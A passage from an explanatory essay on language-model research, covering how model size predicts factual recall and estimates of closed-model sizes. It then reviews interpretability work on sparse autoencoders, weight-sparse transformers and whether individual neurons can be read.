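Li collected 1,400 questions about such facts, including founding years and the research areas of little-known computer scientists. Li used six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions by difficulty. Each model's level contained the questions that it answered correctly and the next smaller model did not. Questions that none of the six could answer formed a seventh level. A model's overall score is its average across the seven levels.

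Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. On the fitted line, a model with a billion parameters answers about 24% of the questions, one with 35 billion about 49%, and one with 2.8 trillion about 79%. Testing Kimi K3, which was not among the 93 models, would be a good check on the last figure.

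Some of this relationship comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by which models could answer them and discarded those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours questions on which size matters. When Li left each model out of the fit in turn and predicted its size from its score, the typical error was still only a factor of about 1.5. The relationship therefore holds for models that had no part in the sorting, but it might be weaker for questions chosen another way.

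For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found in experiments that a model using few of its parameters at a time stored almost as much as a dense one. A fact about a bridge can be stored in an expert that is idle for nearly every token, as long as the router selects that expert when someone asks about the bridge.

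### No improvement at a fixed size

Li then tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to recall, doubling density would raise scores as much as doubling size does, by about 4.5 points. With density doubling every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated rise was only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

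The result rules out improvement at the pace of the densing law, but recall per parameter could still be improving slowly. At the upper end of the interval, it would double about every 14 months.

Li made the same comparison for standard benchmarks, using scores that developers had published:

| Benchmark | Models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
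| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 points |

For models of a given size, GPQA-Diamond scores rose by about 24 points a year, while SimpleQA scores hardly changed. The samples are small, and developers choose which scores to publish. Still, the pattern matches the experiments with VibeThinker-3B, which did far better on mathematics than its size would suggest but lagged on knowledge.

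Letting models reason before answering raised their recall scores by only 2.3 points on average, across 30 models tested with and without reasoning. Most of the gain was on questions of medium difficulty, and there was none on the hardest. Reasoning may help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

The flat trend has at least two possible explanations other than a limit on storage. Newer models often refuse to answer when they are unsure, and Li scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so more frequent refusals could hide some improvement. Developers may also have favored training text that teaches mathematics and programming over text about obscure museums. The flat trend describes what developers have put into their models, which may be less than the models could hold.

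### Estimating the size of GPT-5.5

Li also used the fitted line in reverse, to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then repeated the analysis, corrected two problems, and got about 1.5 trillion.

The first problem was that the scoring code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it did not. Scores could be negative because the original method subtracted a point for each wrong answer. If a small model answers 5% of the questions at some level correctly and 45% wrongly, and refuses the rest, its score should be −40%, but the code recorded 0%. A larger model with 40% right and 20% wrong scores 20% either way, so the code cut the gap between them from 60 points to 20.

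When score rises more slowly with size, a given lead in score corresponds to a larger lead in size. Each additional 10 points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the code's scoring and by 2.3 without it, so small differences in how small models were scored led to large differences in the estimates for the biggest ones.

The second problem was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, some were about a researcher who shares a name with others, but didn't specify which person.

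The trend over time remained flat in the reanalysis. The two researchers controlled for differences between developers and between model families, excluded the models used to sort the questions, and tried both scoring methods. In every case, the change at a fixed model size was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction.

In the revised paper, Li credits their work, removes the penalty for wrong answers and drops 89 faulty questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that range may be too narrow, because only a few of the open models in the fit have a trillion parameters or more.

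Refusals can distort the estimates further. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% without extended reasoning, which implies about 1.3 trillion parameters, while the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which implies 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model's greater tendency to refuse and treats the 236 billion figure as a lower limit. The method can roughly rank models by how much they will recall, but it can't establish the size of a particular closed model.

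### Could a billion parameters be enough to reason?

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy has suggested that about a billion parameters could be enough for a "cognitive core", a small model that reasons well and looks up the facts it needs.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains the appeal of small models in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* Someone who asks which email in their inbox is most important doesn't need a model that also stores the order of the kings of England. A small model could run on a phone all the time at almost no cost, and a search could supply background facts when needed. Mixture-of-experts models already avoid much of the unnecessary computation, but they must still keep every fact in memory.

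Goedecke doubts that the separation will work, for two reasons. People learn ways of reasoning from concrete examples and only later apply them more generally. If models do the same, the stored examples may be part of the skill, so removing them could remove it too. Good reasoning may also depend on broad concepts that small models lack. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet".

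The densing law is encouraging for Karpathy's proposal. At a doubling every 3.5 months, a model with a billion parameters would match today's 35-billion-parameter models in about 18 months. The law also weakens Goedecke's second objection, at least for the abilities that benchmarks test. A model with 35 billion parameters could earn nearly the same score as a 235-billion-parameter model from July 2025 only seven months later, so a score near that level does not require the larger size. But the larger model may have had other concepts that the benchmarks did not require.

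Li's results support the other half of the proposal, that a small model will have to look up most facts. On the fitted line, a billion-parameter model answers only about a quarter of the questions, and that share has hardly changed in three years. The results also suggest that large models use part of their extra size to store facts, which would be wasted space in a model that could search.

Neither set of results resolves Goedecke's first objection. Reasoning scores rose at a fixed model size while factual recall stayed about the same, but no one removed the facts to test whether the reasoning would survive. The results are therefore equally compatible with a reasoning core that works without them and with one that depends on thousands of stored examples.

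The obscure facts in Li's test also differ from the knowledge Goedecke has in mind. A model can probably reason well without knowing when a museum opened, but perhaps not without knowing how museums, contracts or illnesses usually work. In the experiment by Pouransari and colleagues, a separate memory made up for missing parameters on specific facts but helped much less with common knowledge. Testing the proposal directly would require training models of the same size on text with and without particular kinds of knowledge, letting them all look things up, and comparing how well they reason about unfamiliar problems.

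## Unpacking networks into larger, sparser ones

People who want to understand a network often have to make it larger first. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a readable description needs more entries than the layer has neurons, because each feature needs its own entry. Researchers usually produce such descriptions with sparse autoencoders, but the number of features they find depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. Networks trained to be readable from the start give a better idea of how much larger a readable network has to be. In one small language model, readable layers needed eight times as many neurons as ordinary ones to predict text equally well.

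### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer of the network they are studying. It has a long dictionary of entries, each with its own direction, and it rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few entries. This takes two steps:

1. **Encoding.** For each entry, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The result, zᵢ, is the strength of entry i, and for most entries it should be zero.
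2. **Decoding.** The autoencoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to rebuild the activations.

Training reduces the average of

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where x is the original activations and x′ the rebuilt ones. The first term is the squared error. The second charges for the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets the price.

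The three primaries that share a plane make a small example. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these directions, the encoder uses them as its weights, and all the constants are zero:

| Input | Activations | Weighted sums (red, green, blue) | After ReLU | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
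| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

The autoencoder rebuilds red perfectly. For the mixture, it uses the right two entries but at half their proper strength, which leaves a squared error of 0.25.

A dictionary with four entries pointing right, left, up and down would rebuild every colour perfectly, so training on the error alone would select it. But it needs two entries for green, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87. At λ = 0.1, the loss for green is then 0.137, compared with 0.1 when green has its own entry. The colour dictionary has the lower average loss as long as fewer than about one in ten inputs are mixtures. The method therefore relies on features being sparse, just as superposition does.

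A program that searched for the best combination of entries would get the mixture right too. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method because they worried that a search could recover features that the network itself can't use.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million entries

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion sets of activations from their language model, which has one layer of 512 neurons. One entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

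Looking at single neurons would not have revealed this feature. Only one neuron had Arabic script among the 20 texts that activated it most, and only in one of them. The entry's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The researchers also trained a second model from different random weights, with its own dictionary, and found an entry that was active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91.

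Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They found entries for the Golden Gate Bridge and for brain science, among many others, and some responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. In each of their three dictionaries, some entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

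| Entries in the dictionary | Never active | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. The rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

These figures don't give a total for Sonnet. Each doubling of the dictionary increased the number of entries in use by a factor of about 1.6, with no sign of levelling off. An entry for something that comes up less than once in 10 million tokens could also look inactive when it isn't. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of inactive entries, which would raise the number in use.

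### Why the count depends on the dictionary

A larger dictionary can split one broad entry into several narrow ones. Suppose a network represents a spaniel as (1, 0.3) and a terrier as (1, −0.3), where the first number means "dog" and the second tells the breeds apart. At λ = 0.1, three possible dictionaries have these losses:

| Entries | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
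| Spaniel; terrier | 0 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Dog; towards spaniel; towards terrier | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With one entry, training produces "dog". With two, it produces the two breeds instead. Even with three, keeping just the two breeds would work better than adding a separate entry for "dog", although the network built its activations from "dog" and a difference between breeds. With a hundred breeds, there could be a hundred entries. Whether the network then has one dog feature or a hundred depends on the definition of a feature.

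Small dictionaries also leave out rare features, and a dictionary of the right size sometimes does too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The most common features were about 20,000 times as common as the rarest. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The best, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 43%.

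Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. In data like these, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an autoencoder can remove most of the error without learning the rest. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other kinds of autoencoder still recovered almost none.

Real activations may be easier or harder to break down into features than these artificial ones. But a method could explain 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations and still miss most of the features. Any figure calculated from a count of the features found is unreliable for the same reason, including the minimum width for distillation that Sarkar and Deka proposed.

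### High scores for the wrong features

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. But autoencoders that could not have learned much about the model can also score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on how well a language model could describe their entries (0.87 against 0.90), how well they rebuilt activations (0.79 against 0.85), and how well they made targeted changes to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

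In one version, though, "near" only meant that each entry's direction had to keep an overlap of 0.8 with its random start. Such a direction can still have an overlap of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the start, so training could move the entries a long way towards real features. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the scores are insensitive than that random directions are good enough.

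Randomising the network itself gives similar results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies that had random weights. The researchers had a language model describe what each autoencoder entry responds to, then tested whether the description was good enough to recognise new examples. In many cases the trained and random networks scored similarly, especially for the larger models.

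A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find an easily described entry for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a different random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

One measure, the range of tokens an entry responds to, did separate trained from random networks. In trained networks, this range was wider in later layers, while in random ones entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An entry that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures is therefore much better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, even if both get the same score.

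In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested an autoencoder on a network whose correct dictionary was known. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on a token. Each layer's output was therefore exactly a sum of eight known directions, one per active neuron. The autoencoder also had 8,192 entries, with eight active at a time, so it could have learned the correct dictionary.

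The autoencoder rebuilt the output with an error of only 3.8%, but the average overlap between a neuron's direction and the closest entry was just 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.709 for a transcoder, a related method that predicts a layer's output from its input and so has to copy what the layer does. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the entries are the units the network uses, even when the network really is built from a sparse list. Another response to these doubts is to go back to the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

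### Overlaps that different models share

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that two networks often put the same features close together. If networks packed features at random, these groupings would differ. The researchers used autoencoders with 32,768 entries for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and compared the overlap between entries' directions with the similarity of their written descriptions.

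They found 459,229 pairs that overlapped by more than 0.4 and had a counterpart in the other model, even though the descriptions within each pair had little in common. Places and programming data types, for example, overlap in several models. Two language models checked each pair for an indirect connection, and at least one model found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of cases.

Some of the other pairs may still be faintly related. Gong and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini an overlapping pair and a pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less, and asked which was more closely related. It chose the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that Beethoven might overlap with frustration because people write about his deafness.

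The pattern also held in larger Llama and Gemma models for some kinds of feature, such as places, but not clearly for others. The evidence also depends on autoencoder entries, which are themselves open to doubt. Both small models were trained on large collections of English text, so the overlaps they share may come from the text.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with polysemantic neurons being purely accidental. If they arose by chance from the starting weights, as in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, each network would combine different features. Some of the overlap may also be useful, as in the toy models with correlated features, so treating all of it as interference would overstate the damage.

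### Training a network with few connections

Researchers have also tried to train networks that pack their features less tightly. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced the Softmax Linear Unit (SoLU), a replacement for the usual nonlinear function that lowers the average activity of neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that SoLU increased the share of neurons responding to a single recognisable concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that reducing a neuron's weaker responses can hide its other meanings without removing them.

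At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. A network whose neurons each have only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with every weight and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left. Training continues to adjust the zeroed weights, so unlike in ordinary pruning, a weight can come back if it grows large enough.

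They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on general Python code.

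The circuit for closing a string has nine weights. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string ends, an attention head attends to the token where the first neuron is active and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. But two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, and the model did close them with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had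 seen is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

### What the sparse weights cost

Reducing the number of nonzero weights while keeping the total number of parameters fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because each neuron then had fewer connections. Readability therefore required a larger network, even though most of its weights were zero.

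Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of the hardware. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, nearly all the multiplications are by zero, but graphics processors are built to multiply full grids of numbers. The Nvidia H100 does this about 16 times faster than other arithmetic, so skipping the zeros saves much less than one would expect. The 100- to 1,000-fold figure therefore overstates how much more information a readable network has to hold.

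Counting only the nonzero weights underestimates the storage a sparse network needs, because their positions must be stored too. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each position takes about 11 bits, on top of the bits for the weight's value.

The method has not been scaled to large models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as an open problem in November 2026. Some nodes also still served several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models, a few thousand dimensions wide, were too narrow to avoid it.

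To get around the cost, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators that convert activations between the two models' layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They tried this on only two tasks with a four-layer model, and the effect was weaker on the second task.

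### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the whole network does it. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the advantage was less consistent on the third.

The author then made up a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these right, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. No part of the model could have learned the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

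Some circuits for real tasks also failed where the full model succeeded. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to continue with the pronoun that matched the first name. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman. When both people had the same gender, the full model chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost never did. They apparently relied on picking the pronoun that didn't fit the second name, which works only when the genders differ.

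The author blames the search rather than the sparse training, but the factor of 16 comes from the same kind of search, so it is less certain than it looks. The post's circuits may also be less faithful than OpenAI's, because the author set everything outside the circuit to zero instead of to its average, which gave smaller circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined individual weights instead of circuits. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the network's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a rule describing those places. They counted the weight as interpretable if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

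By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from OpenAI were reliably interpretable. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same design, both trained on simple stories. The share was 9.6% in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. For Pythia-70M, it was 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lacked a short description. Many of them have so little effect that it is hard to tell what they do.

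### Eight times as many neurons

The children's-story model of Korznikov and colleagues had 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active at a time, and predicted text as well as an ordinary model with one-eighth as many (1,024). Descriptions of its neurons written by a language model were good enough to classify new examples correctly 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary model's neurons and 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached only 66.7%, so width alone did not make neurons readable.

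The extra neurons raise the number of parameters in each of these layers from about 0.5 million to 4.2 million. When fewer neurons are allowed to be active, the model needs more neurons in total to reach the same loss, though not in proportion. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required about 2.3 times as many neurons in total.

The descriptions still failed for about one example in seven, so the model is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' conclusion that limiting activity can't make every neuron monosemantic.

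Korznikov and colleagues then packed one of the readable sparse layers back into a smaller one by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer's 8,192. The copy had an error of 7.8%. Each sparse neuron was spread mainly over about 20 ordinary ones, and each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined words for parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

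This is the most direct evidence so far that compressing a layer makes its neurons polysemantic, since the researchers could compare the compressed layer with the readable version. It also suggests that an ordinary layer is a compressed form of a wider one, as Elhage and colleagues had proposed. It doesn't show how much further an ordinary layer could be compressed. Children's stories use a limited range of ideas, so a readable version of a large language model might need far more than eight times as many neurons. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have millions of entries, but the researchers chose how many there would be, so that number isn't a better estimate.

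## Can individual neurons be read after all?

Researchers unpack networks into larger, sparser ones because they expect single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons of recent language models and found that a short description fits most of them. Critics reply that knowing when a neuron is active is much less than understanding the network, and that larger models need more neurons for every prediction. Readable neurons would not necessarily make a network easier to compress, because a short description leaves out most of what a neuron's weights could store.

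### Why researchers gave up on neurons

"Zoom In", the 2020 paper that described the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, also traced where the network's signal for cars went next. The signal seemed to spread over several neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

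For language models, some of the main evidence comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, from just one or a few neurons. If a neuron is active on 95 of 100 French passages and on 400 passages in other languages, it misses little French, but only 19% of the passages that activate it are French. Such a neuron could be polysemantic or could represent something broader, such as Romance languages.

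In the early layers, researchers found neurons that were active on many unrelated word sequences. The models represented a phrase such as "social security" by a combination of these neurons. Statistics of the weights suggested that the first quarter of the layers used much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to a single thing, such as Python code, but the researchers could not show conclusively that a neuron responds to nothing else.

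Attempts to describe neurons one at a time also went badly. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

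### What a neuron adds to the model

The neurons in most current language models are more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and the up value. It applies a smooth version of ReLU to the gate and multiplies the result by the up value. If the gate is 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives −5.7. If the gate is −3 and the up value is 2, the activation is only −0.3. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these its two poles.

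The model then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the token's own list, which serves as the transformer's shared memory. A neuron therefore always changes the token's list along the same line, in one direction or the other, no matter what activated it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

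Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to read what a neuron adds. The lens measures how small changes at one layer affect later parts of the model, averages this effect over many places in many texts, and uses the average to translate a direction into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

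These readings contain errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some places in a text add a lot of noise to the J-lens's average, and their improved version also has to filter out spurious words. A noisy reading could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there. The 1% figure also doesn't count how many different situations activate a neuron, which the older studies examined. For example, the neuron for "John" passes the newer test but fails the older one.

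### Circuits built from neurons

Earlier work had suggested that explaining a model's behaviour takes far more neurons than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference arose because earlier comparisons used a layer's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. A single active neuron can change every number in that output, so even a simple mechanism seems to involve most of the numbers. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, they needed circuits only about a hundredth as large. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

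One of their tests was whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They checked whether the model still preferred the right verb when they fixed every neuron outside a circuit at its average activation, and whether it lost that preference when they fixed the neurons inside the circuit instead. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly.

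They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

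The 23 neurons fit together well partly because people chose them for their descriptions, and the other 234 may not fit as well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Matching autoencoders is also a modest standard, since most autoencoders recovered few of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. But neurons are part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates it and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret.

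### Did researchers misread the image models?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing that networks hardly pack unrelated concepts together at all. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit for cars and dogs in 2019, but Cammarata now thinks they misread it. Storing "car" among the dog neurons would be useful only if a later layer recovered it, and Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. The neuron for cats and cars may also simply respond to a V shape that both share. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes this argument to Cammarata.

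The strongest part of the argument concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where Cammarata and others had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames both the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look less interpretable than they were. Designers have since changed the architecture of image networks to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with these changes, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

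The new network had the same size and training data as the original, so the new architecture should not have helped if the last layer had been confusing simply because there were more features than neurons. The change could still have affected which features the last layer needs, so the experiment does not completely rule out superposition in the original. The argument also covers only InceptionV1, and the poor results for AlexNet's neurons need a separate explanation.

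Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to more than one thing, but argues that these things are usually related. During training, a neuron starts responding to things connected to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think its responses were unrelated. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Many of its seemingly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". The tool used to interpret the neuron missed this connection because it examined only the preceding text.

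People can find a connection between almost any two things, so a plausible story about a neuron in a trained network is weak evidence. Watching the neuron during training gives better evidence, because the order in which its responses appear can contradict the story. The overlaps that Gong and colleagues found in several language models also fit this account better than they fit accidental packing, which would differ from one model to the next. But for most of the overlapping pairs, neither of the two models they used to check for a plausible connection found one.

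### Coarser concepts in smaller networks

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and they were broadly readable at every size. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to read. The smaller networks instead used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

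A small example shows why training might prefer coarse concepts. Suppose a language model with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next word after "spaniel", "terrier", "sedan" or "van", which are all equally common. Half the time, "barked" follows either dog and "braked" follows either vehicle. The other half of the time, each of the four has its own next word.

Grouping related words gives a lower loss. If the neuron is on for both dogs and off for both vehicles, then after a dog the model can give "barked" a probability of ½ and each of the two breed-specific words ¼. The average loss is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, or 1.04. If the neuron is on for "spaniel" and "sedan" instead, four next words are equally likely, and the loss is ln 4, or 1.39.

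That advantage disappears if related words have no next words in common. Each of the four would then have a single next word of its own, and the loss would be ln 2, or 0.69, for either grouping. The four features in the example by Bricken and colleagues were like this, so a neuron could combine any two of them equally well. The features in the main toy models of Elhage and colleagues were independent, so a small model had no coarse concept to use and could only drop features or pack them together. Features of real images and text are often related, which makes coarse concepts a realistic third option.

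*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* provides some independent support for Cammarata's account. In larger Pythia models, some features split into finer ones, as the account predicts, but others gained a dedicated neuron, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

Korznikov and colleagues' results with a children's-story model seem to conflict with Cammarata's claim. When they trained a small layer to copy a readable one, each neuron in the copy mixed many of the original neurons, including unrelated ones. But both could be right, because a copy has to preserve every distinction in the original layer, while a small network that learns directly from data can leave some out. The ordinary story model is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it did learn from data, and descriptions of its neurons did only a little better than guessing. Newer tools might describe those neurons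 better.

If smaller networks use coarser concepts, they are not compressed copies of larger ones. A network with one car neuron may be unable to tell a taxi from a sports car, although a combination of neurons for colour, shape and setting could preserve part of the difference. Smaller networks would then lose fine distinctions, much as the many-features account predicts, but not because of superposition.

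### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata then did a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, and found that about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Results were similar for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, the neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, so a strict observer might count three jobs where a lenient one would count one. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% only a rough guide. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active.

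Counting each pole separately also hides one kind of superposition. A neuron that was positive for one feature and negative for another would count as two poles that each represent one feature, even if the features were unrelated. A layer could therefore represent up to twice as many unrelated features as it has neurons and still get a perfect score.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a less subjective way to count jobs. For each strong activation of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used it. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They also report that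 some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

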